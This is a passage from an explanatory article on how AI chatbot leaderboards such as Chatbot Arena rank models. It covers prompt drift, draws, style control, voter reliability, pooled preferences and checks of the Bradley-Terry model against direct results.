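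That evidence comes from models that actually met. It has much less bearing on models from different years, and prompts have changed a great deal over the years. Singh and colleagues tracked the languages of arena prompts from April 2023 to January 2025:

| Language | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| English | From over 80% to nearly 50% |
| Russian | From 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024 |
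| Chinese | From 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, then 6.2% in January 2025 |

Chinese prompts peaked when the site launched a Chinese leaderboard, so an arena can change its prompt mix by adding a leaderboard. The shares of mathematics, coding and longer conversations also grew.

Drift in the prompts does no harm if every model is on the site before and after the change, because every pairing then gets the same blend of old and new prompts. This stops being true when models retire, as Singh and colleagues' simulation of a retired model showed. In the example with the reference model, suppose 20% of the site's prompts are hard in its first year and 80% in its third. The second model arrives early and retires, the first arrives late, and the reference stays throughout. The two identical models end up with scores 140 points apart. Since Arena keeps counting the votes on retired models,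 its oldest scores still reflect the prompts of 2023.

A launch can change the mix of prompts much faster. When Google's image model nicknamed nano-banana drew many people to the site in August 2025, Arena found some of them asking for pictures in a section whose models could not produce any, and it filtered those prompts out. A popular new text model could also attract a particular kind of visitor, and the change in prompts would be harder to spot. Arena notes that preliminary scores may shift "as community prompts and votes evolve after public launch". *Similar Models, Broken Odds* looked for a launch effect and found little. Unrelated pairs that had entered within 14 days of each other came out at 0.99, almost exactly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and the share of a pair's votes from the launch period made no difference. These results are reassuring about matches between newcomers,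 but they don't show whether a newcomer's early votes are still a sound basis for its score a year later.

Changing how votes are collected has the same effect as drift, but it happens suddenly. In May 2026, Arena began counting converted chats, which added harder prompts for the models then on the site but not for those that had already been retired.

An arena could in principle choose a target mix of prompts and reweight each pairing's votes to match it, but it would not have enough votes. Spread evenly across pairings, the votes would come to about a hundred per pairing, or only about four for each of the 24 kinds of prompt in that check. If a pairing had no votes on Russian coding questions, reweighting could not make up for the missing votes.

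### Draws and easy prompts

Discrimination is difficult to observe directly, but draws give some evidence of it. Both of the older formulas for ties assume that two competitors draw more often when they are closer in strength. If a prompt with low k makes any two models look alike, draws should depend on the prompt instead.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on three sets of arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that read images. Draws made up 30–40% of each set. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicted each result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. In a second run, they still predicted every result, including draws, but did not update the ratings after a draw.

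Throwing away a third of the evidence made the predictions slightly better. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for a running version of Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for Xbox games. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no gain, so the improvement did not come from making fewer updates. The differences are small. On the search data, Bradley-Terry went from predicting 46.3% of results correctly to 47.3%. All four systems also updated their ratings vote by vote, so the result may not carry over to the joint fit that Arena uses.

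GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0, which have one right answer. Other scores made no significant difference, except that the most subjective prompts produced fewer draws. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were less common only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where they were still 0.89–0.96 times as likely. Because a language model assigned the difficulty scores, the exact ratios may not be reliable, but the weak link between draws and the closeness of the models' ratings comes from the votes themselves.

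If easy prompts cause many of the draws, counting a draw as half a win for each side makes scores depend on the prompt mix. Suppose A wins 70% of its decisive votes against B. With 30% draws, the half-win rule gives A 64% of the points, which is a lead of 100 Elo points. If easier prompts raise the share of draws to 40%, A's lead falls to 85, although its record in decisive votes is the same. Dropping the draws would make A's lead 147 in both cases, but it would also discard the draws that mean two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that future rating systems take account of the prompt instead.

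### Separate boards for separate prompts

Arena deals with varied prompts by fitting separate leaderboards to the votes on particular kinds of prompt, such as coding or mathematics, in addition to the overall ranking. This helps because, in the formula for favoured models, a model's bonus for code becomes part of its strength if all the votes are on code.

In November 2025 Arena added eight boards for occupational fields, including law and government, medicine and healthcare, and business. It also added an Expert board for very specific prompts that require deep reasoning. The older Hard board covers about a third of all prompts, while the Expert board covers only 5.5%. According to Arena, the Expert prompts produce "sharper separations between models", which means that their k is high.

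Sharper prompts make each vote more informative. Near an even match, the information in a vote grows with the square of k, so one vote at k = 2 is worth four at k = 1. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) similarly suggests using curated prompts in demanding subjects and expert judges to separate closely matched leaders. But selecting prompts leaves fewer votes. The Expert board has 5.5% of the votes, which makes the uncertainty in each score about 4.3 times as large. Gaps between models would therefore have to be more than four times as wide as on the full board to separate them equally well. For the Hard board, the factor is about 1.7. The Expert board is still the better choice for a reader with expert questions, because it measures performance on that kind of question, but its ranking is less precise.

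The boundaries between categories also change. In October 2025 Arena found that its coding category included prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks, and removed them from the category, including for past votes. Each category still mixes different kinds of prompts, so if coding prompts shift from short functions to whole applications, retired models keep the coding scores they earned on short functions.

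Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method developed on Chatbot Arena data, produces a separate ranking for each prompt. Hardly any prompt has enough votes to compute a ranking directly, so the researchers trained a language model to predict it. Given a prompt, the language model returns a Bradley-Terry strength for every ranked model. The differences between these strengths give the probability of each possible vote. Because all the strengths can change from one prompt to the next, the method can represent both a prompt's discrimination and the models it favours. It can also rank models for any collection of prompts, including one company's own, and pick the model most likely to give the best answer to a new request. In tests on arena votes, it captured differences that the averaged leaderboard misses. However, the ranking for a single prompt is a forecast from votes on other prompts, so its accuracy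 depends on how well the trained model identifies similar prompts.

### Does the overall board mislead?

If splitting the votes into groups changes the models' order a lot, the overall ranking may describe nobody's preferences. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that this has happened. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from a public set of arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and 388 more to groups of at least 50 votes, divided by language, language family, task, or a combination of these.

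In their results, language affects the rankings far more than task does. Rankings for single languages have a much wider range of scores than the overall ranking and predict the votes in their own group much better, while rankings for single tasks are hardly better than the overall one. The overall top five models moved by an average of 5 to 14 places between language families. Grok-4, one of those five, ranked last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

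Language plausibly matters, because models differ in how well they handle each language. If the effect is large, the shift away from English between 2023 and 2025 will also have changed scores. But most of the study's striking numbers are much weaker evidence than they look.

Of the decisive votes, 72% cancel out, meaning that each is offset by an opposite vote on the same two models (the abstract says nearly two-thirds). Votes cancel this way in any close match. If every user has the same tastes and one model's answers are better 64% of the time, then 36 of every 100 votes go to the other model and cancel 36 of the winner's, so 72% cancel without any conflict between groups of users.

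Moondra and colleagues also say that the top 50 models on Arena's website, which were within 50 points of each other in May 2026, are practically indistinguishable because a 50-point gap means a win rate of only 53%. They calculate that figure with natural logarithms, but the Elo scale uses base 10, which gives about 57%. With 1,000 votes on a pairing, that is more than four standard errors from an even split, which is enough to distinguish two models 50 points apart.

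The wide range of scores within languages has another possible cause. Ranking 52 models means estimating 51 free parameters, and some groups have as few as 50 votes. In a group that small, many models will have won or lost every match, so their fitted scores diverge towards infinity whether or not the voters agree. With 116 languages and ten task categories, most language groups are much smaller than the task groups, and this alone could make language look like the stronger influence. Testing each ranking on the votes used to fit it also favours small groups. Randomly drawn groups had narrower ranges than the language groups, which would be good evidence for a language effect if the random groups were equally small.

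The comparison graph is a problem here too, as Moondra and colleagues acknowledge. In the Italian creative-writing votes, a version of Llama 4 beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an Amazon model. No vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other, but the fit still ranked all four.

The paper's main proposal is to replace the single ranking with a small portfolio of rankings. A portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings gives the actual winner a probability of winning that meets a chosen threshold. Five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covers 21% at the same threshold. For a threshold of 65%, one such portfolio consists of the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge.

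Those five groups probably don't represent the tastes of everyone on Arena, and they don't need to in order to cover most votes. Suppose five rankings are in random order, with gaps so wide that each predicts every match with near certainty. Each has an even chance of being right about a given vote, so the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 32. Five arbitrary rankings would therefore cover about 97% of the votes. A fairer test would assign each user to a ranking in advance, by language for example, and then check its predictions on new votes.

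### The same prompts for everyone

An organiser can fix the prompts beforehand instead of sorting them afterwards. If every model answers every prompt, no model can get an easier set. In the mathematics tests, for example, 20 models each answered every question 80 times. Scores still depend on how sharply the prompts separate strong models from weak ones and on which models they favour, but every pair of models is compared on the same prompts.

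Human judges are too expensive for comparing every pair of models, since 427 models would need 90,951 votes for a single prompt. Researchers therefore often use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind, compares each model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced the fixed opponent with a round-robin between 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders to offset its bias towards one position. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement, rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

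Xu and colleagues also propose a version that needs fewer matches, based on Swiss-system chess. It places a new model using a search much like Inclusion Arena's placement matches. The number of opponents grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of models, so a newcomer to a list of 20 needs five opponents instead of all 20, and a newcomer to a list as long as Arena's would need nine. The ranking was nearly as good as with the full round-robin. The opponents still differ from model to model, but every match uses the whole set of prompts, so the conditions are identical.

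This approach replaces human voters with a model judge, which has its own inconsistencies. On 4–8% of the prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred one model to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 21–23%. Agreement with Chatbot Arena does not show that the fixed prompts solved anything, because drift and retirement affect Arena's ranking.

A fixed set of prompts also ages. Developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and it stops reflecting what people ask. (Open arenas are not entirely safe from this. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025.)

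### Equal weight for every task

Some organisers keep several kinds of task and fix how much each one counts. Google DeepMind and Kaggle do this on Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Game Arena ranked 39 models from 147,015 matches in ten games. There were 29,932 matches of poker and 8,838 of chess, so an unweighted fit would have given poker more than three times as much influence as chess. Game Arena instead divides the weight of each match by the number of matches in that game, so every game contributes a tenth of the total.

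The site controls the other conditions much as a football league does with home and away matches. Where order can matter, it can have two models play again from the same random starting conditions with their seats swapped. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games.

Once the conditions are controlled, the organisers can safely run fewer matches. Their scheduler starts with the same target number of matches for every pairing and lowers it once the order of the two models is more than 95% certain. Models within 40 Elo points of each other played almost all of their original target, while those at least 500 points apart played 15.5% of it. The schedule needed 61.7% fewer matches than a uniform one. When Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on a complete chess round-robin between 18 models, it used 1,462 of the 6,120 games and found the same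 top five every time.

Even with equal weights, a ranking can depend on which tasks are included. In the first release of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level, at 247 and 243 points. Opus 5 had beaten Sol in every board game of pure strategy except chess, and Sol had won at poker and bargaining. Five of the ten games are board games in which both sides see everything. If two of them were replaced with card games, Sol might well lead. Plomecka and colleagues concede that equal weights ignore how much the games overlap and how well each one separates models. They tried six other ways of combining the games. Each kept at least four of the top five models but changed the order somewhat (Kendall's tau was 0.92–0.95).

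An arena could use the same method to give coding, writing and mathematics equal weight. It would then rank models for an imaginary user who divides requests equally among the three. Game Arena is even further from ordinary use, because it ranks models on games such as Dark Hex, which few people need a chatbot to play well.

### Choosing the prompts that tell models apart

An organiser who can choose prompts can also look for those with the highest discrimination. This risks changing the target, since prompts that separate two models well may be rare in real use. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. If their method picks a prompt more often than its share of the target mix, it scales down the evidence from that prompt in proportion.

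The evidence works like two bets, one on each model, that each start with a stake of 1. At a moderate bet, a vote for a model multiplies its stake by 1.2 and a vote against it multiplies the stake by 0.8. The importance weight then adjusts both stakes. When one stake reaches 20, the method declares that model better. If the other model were better, the chance of this error would be at most 5%, however the method chose its prompts. A sorting algorithm decides which two models to compare next, so most pairings never take place.

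The researchers tried this on existing votes, using another language model to guess which prompts would be informative. The table compares the method with a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes. Agreement is the share of votes in each pairing that match the ranking, averaged across pairings. A random order would score about 50%.

| Data | Models | Votes used | Agreement | Agreement, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
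| Arena votes | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| A smaller set of arena votes | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback, another set of comparisons | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Between 7% and 22% of the votes were thus enough for a slightly worse ranking. Most of this reduction comes from skipping pairings and stopping early, and only a small part comes from the choice of prompts. In comparisons between two models, choosing prompts by the method's rule took fewer votes than choosing them at random in just 57–59% of trials. Sorting with a much poorer prompt rule, which usually did worse than random choice, still needed only 17–19% of the votes in the larger arena set.

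The method also only ranks the models, without reliably measuring the gaps between them. A live site that used it would have to give voters prompts instead of letting them write their own. Arena's voters usually judge answers to their own questions, so they know what a useful answer would look like, while someone judging answers to a stranger's question about Romanian tax law would have to guess.

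## How voters change the result

An arena's voters choose to take part, write their own prompts and judge the answers by their own taste, and Arena lets them vote as often as they like. A football league, by contrast, assigns the same referee to many matches, so anyone who suspects that a referee is lenient can compare that referee's matches with the rest.

Voters can change a ranking because they share a bias, vote carelessly or dishonestly, or want different things. Arenas have good tools for handling shared biases, tools that partly address careless or dishonest votes, and very few for real disagreement.

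### One voter for each prompt

A voter affects a match in much the same ways as a prompt does. Suppose models A and B have strengths a and b, and the prompt has discrimination k and gives them bonuses f_A and f_B. The voter adds a reliability θ, which measures how closely the votes follow strength, and a personal liking for each model, g_A and g_B. The log-odds that A wins are then

θk(a − b) + (f_A + g_A) − (f_B + g_B)

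If only one person votes on each prompt, the data can identify only the product θk and the sums f + g, not their separate parts. A run of nearly random votes may come from a careless voter or from a careful one who asks easy questions. A model that keeps winning with one user may suit that user's taste or may be good at the Python questions the user asks.

Many votes from the same person on varied prompts would help separate the two, but few people vote often. Early Arena voters averaged fewer than three votes each. Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI, runs a rival arena where about 60% of users took part in three or fewer comparisons, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

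Arena's video leaderboards were an exception when they opened in August 2025. People requested videos on a public Discord server, where others could also see the results and vote on them. Arena revealed the models' names after two votes and counted only the votes cast before that. Two people could therefore judge the same pair of videos, and any difference between their votes had to come from the voters. Arena published one ranking from all these votes and another from only those cast by the prompts' authors. After the video arena moved to Arena's own website, only authors could vote, and Arena dropped the separate ranking in March 2026.

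### Terms for shared biases

A home team in football wins more often than its strength alone would predict. The Bradley-Terry model can account for this with one extra term, h, which is the same for every club:

log-odds that i beats j at home = λᵢ − λⱼ + h

An arena has no home ground, but it does have a left and a right side of the screen, and answers that differ in length and formatting. If voters tend to favour one side or the longer answer, whichever model wrote it, each of these biases can have its own term:

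log-odds that the left answer wins = λᵢ − λⱼ + δ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here δ is the advantage of being on the left, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. The fit estimates δ and each γ together with the strengths.

Position bias has little effect on the ranking if the site randomly chooses which model appears on each side. Suppose A is 100 Elo points better than B, and being on the left adds 50 points to a model's lead. A's effective lead is 150 points on the left and 50 on the right, and its average win rate corresponds to a lead of 98. Length bias is more serious because a model that writes long answers tends to do so in every match, so its advantage doesn't average out.

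In August 2024 the site's founders introduced terms for length and formatting, which they called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) begins with a puzzle that users had raised: why did the small GPT-4o mini rank so high, and the Claude models so low? LMSYS measured each answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and counted its headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as almost equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their coefficients were comparable:

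| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that one unit of extra length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28, equivalent to about 43 Elo points. The same increase in lists adds about 5 points. When the fit leaves out length, the formatting coefficients are two to four times as large, presumably because long answers also contain more formatting.

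With all four controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd to a tie for 1st.

The fit can estimate the effect of length because each model's answers vary in length. If a model always wrote twice as much as every rival, no number of votes could show whether it won because of its length or its content.

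Arena later corrected its ranking for emojis and tone as well, using a language model to sort answers into five classes of tone from very negative to very positive. Against neutral answers, very positive ones won 64% of their matches and very negative ones won 54%. Arena attributes the second result to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

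### Is style a bias or part of the answer?

Removing the effect of which side of the screen an answer appears on is uncontroversial, because the side has nothing to do with the answer's quality. Length, layout and tone are part of the answer, so removing their effects can also remove real differences in quality. A clear table can be the most useful part of an answer, and a voter may reasonably prefer a friendly tutor to a curt one.

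Votes don't show whether people chose a longer answer for its length or for the extra explanation. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better, so subtracting the effect of length also subtracts some of the quality. LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials, which could measure how much length matters when the content stays the same, but not whether readers are right to care about it.

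The choice of features also matters a great deal. Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and the time an answer took to load. These are the resulting ranks for four of its 13 entries:

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
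| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason before answering are slower, so controlling for loading time may penalise them for the reasoning that improves their answers. o3 rose to 5th because its answers often arrived without the formatting that the site displays, not because of loading time.

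In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submit a dataset and compare two complete analyses of it. From 2,038 votes, the researchers estimated the effects of nine features while controlling for position and for the two models. They found that voters' apparent preference for long reports was mostly a preference for what those reports contain. When word count was the only feature in the fit, a higher count raised the odds of winning by 28% per standard deviation. With all nine features included, the estimated effect of word count became negative and was indistinguishable from zero, while more figures raised the odds by 68%, a longer running time by 59% and more tables by 58%.

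The better argument for controls is that presentation can hide errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In 37 of the *DSArena* comparisons, one report had better figures and the other was more correct, and users chose the more correct one only 40.5% of the time. (That is 15 cases out of 37, and three language models had decided which report was more correct, so the figure is only suggestive.)

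Developers can exploit such tastes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can gain rank on Chatbot Arena through formatting, and that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data are enough to instil a strong bias. In April 2025 the experimental Llama 4 Maverick turned out to differ from the version Meta released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Chatbot Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

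Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that readers have been able to switch on a correction for accuracy in the text and search rankings since July 2026. The correction adds evidence about accuracy rather than removing the effect of style. Arena labelled more than two million factual claims from about 170,000 matches and combined the labels with the votes, giving accuracy a default weight of 25%. This should keep both inaccurate models and accurate but unhelpful ones from reaching the top.

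Publishing rankings both with and without such corrections seems the best policy, because the raw ranking predicts which answer people will choose, while the style-controlled ranking estimates which they would choose if both answers had the same length and layout. That estimate depends on the kind of request. In August 2025, Arena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry fit as the default for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there.

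### Votes in the middle of a chat

The way a site collects votes can introduce a shared bias, as a source of votes that Arena added in May 2026 shows. In direct chat, a user picks a model by name and talks to it without voting. In March 2026 Arena began experimenting with Battles in Direct, which turned 10% of these sessions into blind comparisons between two randomly drawn models. On 12 May it began counting new votes from these battles toward the leaderboards, and it planned to add the votes from March to May gradually over the following month.

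The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals and make ranks settle sooner, but they differ from ordinary votes. These comparisons come after earlier turns of a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Arena also discards a comparison if the user skips the vote, so every counted vote has a winner. This alone can widen the gaps between models, because ties counted as half-wins narrow them.

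To correct for the two biases in these votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns, Arena added two terms to the fit for its text, vision, search and document arenas:

log-odds that the left answer wins = λᵢ − λⱼ + δd + κo

The indicator d is 1 for a converted chat and 0 for an ordinary match, so δ measures the left side's extra advantage in converted chats. The natural coding for o is 1 if only the left model shares the earlier model's organisation, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates δ and κ from the votes, but the leaderboard uses only the strengths.

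The organisation effect is closer to home advantage than a preference for the model on the left is, and it is more important to correct. Assigning sides at random would largely cancel a left-side preference. But a company whose models are popular in direct chat has many more "home" matches than a small company, so its advantage would remain.

This advantage may not be entirely a bias. An answer may win because it continues the conversation in a familiar style, which is unfair to the other model. It may also win because people who chose that company's model like the way its models write, in which case the correction removes a real preference. A single coefficient shared by all organisations can't separate these two effects, and it will be too large for some companies and too small for others. The problem is worse for Scale AI, because one of the two answers in its comparisons always comes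 from the model the user was already talking to. Scale AI also adds a term for that model.

### Careless and dishonest votes

Votes cast at random mostly blur a ranking. If one vote in ten is a coin flip, a true gap of 100 Elo points shrinks to about 90, but the order stays the same as long as the random votes fall evenly on all models. Dishonest votes are more dangerous because they all push in one direction. For a model that has won half of 10,000 votes against equally strong opponents, 300 false wins are worth about 10 points, which can be enough to change places near the top. (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the leader.)

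A dishonest voter has to know which answer came from which model. Arena ignores votes cast after it reveals the models' names, but users can also ask the models who they are. Arena uses a language model to find prompts meant to expose a model's identity and removes those conversations, which accounted for less than 4% of all votes in July 2025.

A second filter removed about 10% of submitted votes. It counts how often each exact prompt occurs and keeps only a limited number of votes for each of the most frequent 0.5%. This limits the influence of anyone who votes repeatedly with the same prompt, but it also discards honest votes from people who typed the same common question.

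Since September 2025, Arena has also removed users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", whose votes it considers arbitrary. In January 2026, it rebuilt its data pipeline to apply its filters more consistently. This changed the rankings only slightly, although scores based on few votes could move more.

### Rating the voters

Instead of deleting suspicious voters, a ranking method can estimate how reliable each one is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give every voter v a separate reliability:

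P(i beats j, according to voter v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵥ(λᵢ − λⱼ)))

A voter with reliability θ = 0 votes at random. A voter with twice the normal θ picks the better of two models 100 points apart 76% of the time instead of 64%. A voter with a negative θ usually prefers the model that other people rank lower. The fit estimates model strengths and voter reliabilities together, so votes from reliable people count for more.

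Changing the sign of every strength and every θ leaves all the probabilities the same, so the votes fit the reversed ranking equally well. Liu and colleagues rule this out by requiring the reliabilities to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most voters are honest.

They tested the method on 33,000 early arena conversations from 13,000 internet addresses. Estimating a voter's reliability takes many votes, so they kept only people with at least 50. That left 42 voters and 4,321 votes on 20 models. On a measure of how well votes are predicted, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.758 and a plain Bradley-Terry fit scored 0.750. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

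The results were much stronger when the researchers corrupted the votes themselves. For up to half of the voters, they reversed the choices, turned them into ties, replaced them with something other than the original winner, or mixed these changes. The new method cut the inconsistency in the ranking to about 30% of the level under the other methods, except when every corrupted vote became a tie, which hardly affects the order. It also identified the corrupted voters with a score of about 0.9 out of 1.

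On a large arena, few people vote often enough for this to work. On Scale AI's site, users with fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of all comparisons. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that θ mainly measures how well a voter tells models apart and how much they agree with everyone else. A specialist who notices errors that others miss, or an honest member of a minority with different needs, could get a low or even negative θ. The proposed system would warn or exclude voters below a threshold.

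### Two groups with different tastes

Suppose one group of users prefers model X to model Y 70% of the time, and another group prefers X only 40% of the time. All of them vote honestly and carefully. The overall result depends on how many votes each group casts:

| Votes from the first group | X's overall win rate | X's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 147 |
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
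| 20% | 46% | −28 |
| 0% | 40% | −70 |

If each group casts half the votes, X leads Y by 35 points. If the first group casts 20% and the second 80%, X trails by 28 points, although neither the models nor anyone's preferences have changed. This second split can occur even when the groups are the same size, if the second votes four times as often.

Adding a term like the one for home advantage can't correct for this, because a bonus that a group of voters gives to both models cancels, just as a prompt's difficulty does. The fit would need a separate strength for every model in every group, which multiplies the number of values to estimate and makes the rankings for small groups very noisy.

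An arena that knew who its voters were could reweight groups of them to match a chosen population, but someone would still have to decide whose preferences the ranking should represent. Scale AI verifies its users and reports that 88.6% have a college degree, that their median age is 31, and that about a third live in Asia. The mix of voters also changes over time, and the votes on a retired model all come from people who visited while it was available.

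### What pooled votes add up to

When voters disagree, fitting one set of strengths to all their votes ranks models approximately as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it, so its total depends on its average share of support against each rival. The Bradley-Terry model orders competitors by their average win rate when every pair is compared equally often. If votes also follow the voters' rankings, this order matches the Borda count's. On a real arena, some pairings are missing or uneven, so the two orders can differ.

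Such a count can put the majority's favourite model in second place. Suppose 60% of users rank three models in the order X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival 60% of the time. Y beats X only 40% of the time but beats Z every time, so its average win rate is 70%. With equal numbers of votes on each pairing, the Bradley-Terry fit puts Y about 53 points above X. Without Z on the leaderboard, X would be 70 points ahead of Y.

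In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) discuss this in the training of language models on human preferences, which often uses the same formula. They credit the link with the Borda count to earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues. In their comparison of voting rules, Borda-like methods respect unanimous preferences but need not choose a majority's favourite, or a candidate who would beat every other head to head. One alternative they adapt for training is Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a candidate beats, ignores the margins, and would put X first.

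That isn't obviously better, because Y is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of users like X least. Y is therefore a sensible recommendation for someone whose tastes are unknown. The more serious loss is the record of which voters cast which votes, since pooling keeps only the totals for each side of a pairing.

### Keeping a large minority in view

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Bradley-Terry ranking can hide how users' opinions are distributed. In its example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, opinions are more scattered, but every pair of models still splits users 60 to 40 in the same direction. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks the models from a to f for both populations.

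If each user tries the top three models, a, b and c, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first find only the three models they like least. Putting f in the top three would fix this.

Haghtalab and colleagues turn the idea into a test called local stability. A list of the top k models passes unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. For three models the limit is one third, so the list of a, b and c fails in the first population, where 40% of users prefer f to all three. A whole ranking passes if its top one, top two, top three and so on all pass.

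To build such a ranking, the algorithm asks each sampled user to compare several models. It chooses models that serve many of these users well, sets those users aside, and repeats the process with the remaining users. The proven limit on the share of dissatisfied users is too loose to be useful for a short list. At one setting in the paper, the limit is about 19/k for a single list of k models, which is more than 100% for a top five, and the limit for a full ranking is even looser. The case for using the algorithm in practice therefore depends on simulations.

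In their main experiment, Haghtalab and colleagues used a public set of about 140,000 arena votes and kept the 20 best models. They fitted a separate ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then simulated users whose rankings varied around their category's ranking. The number of users in each category was proportional to its share of the votes. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both failed the test. With moderate variation, only the top five failed. With very wide variation, no list failed, because no large group agreed on a missing model. Two versions of the new method passed at every list length and level of variation.

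This shows that a Bradley-Terry ranking can neglect a sizeable group when categories differ by realistic amounts, though it did so at only one or two list lengths. It doesn't show that Arena's real voters form such groups. The simulated users differ by the kind of prompt they send, and each has a fixed ranking of all 20 models, whereas a real person may want one model for code and another for letters. The method also has to choose each user's comparisons as it goes, and the number each user must make grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. A site whose typical visitor votes two or three times would have to get people to stay much longer.

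## Cycles, related models and near-copies

Correcting for opponents' strength depends on chains of results. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the fitted strengths predict how often A will beat C, even if the two have never met. Arena relies on such chains for every pair of models that has not been compared directly. Direct votes between two models show whether the prediction for that pair was right.

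### Checking a chain against direct results

Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add along a chain, so odds multiply. If A beats C at odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat B at 2 to 1. If A instead beats B at 3 to 1, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that strengths reproducing every win rate exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop in the comparison graph. A graph without loops can therefore never reveal a violation. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests have no power on such graphs. The league of four has no loops because A, B, C and D form a chain. Its strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 fit the results perfectly, but some set of strengths would fit almost any other results just as well, so the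 fit is no evidence for the formula.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* uses the many loops in Arena's graph to test the chain rule on 1.8 million votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. For each pair with at least three opponents in common, it compares the log-odds from the pair's direct matches with the log-odds implied by their results against those opponents. The two figures come from separate votes, so the same chance results can't affect both. If the rule holds, the direct figure should rise one for one with the implied figure.

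For models from different companies, head-to-head results closely match what their results against other models imply, with a slope of 0.99. When the two models are related, the stronger one beats the weaker more decisively than those results imply. The slope is 1.28 for two versions of the same model, such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4, 1.23 for two sizes of one generation, and 1.10 for other models from the same lab.

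### How much more decisive

The paper then fits all the strengths together with a multiplier k for each kind of relationship:

log-odds that i beats j = k(λᵢ − λⱼ)

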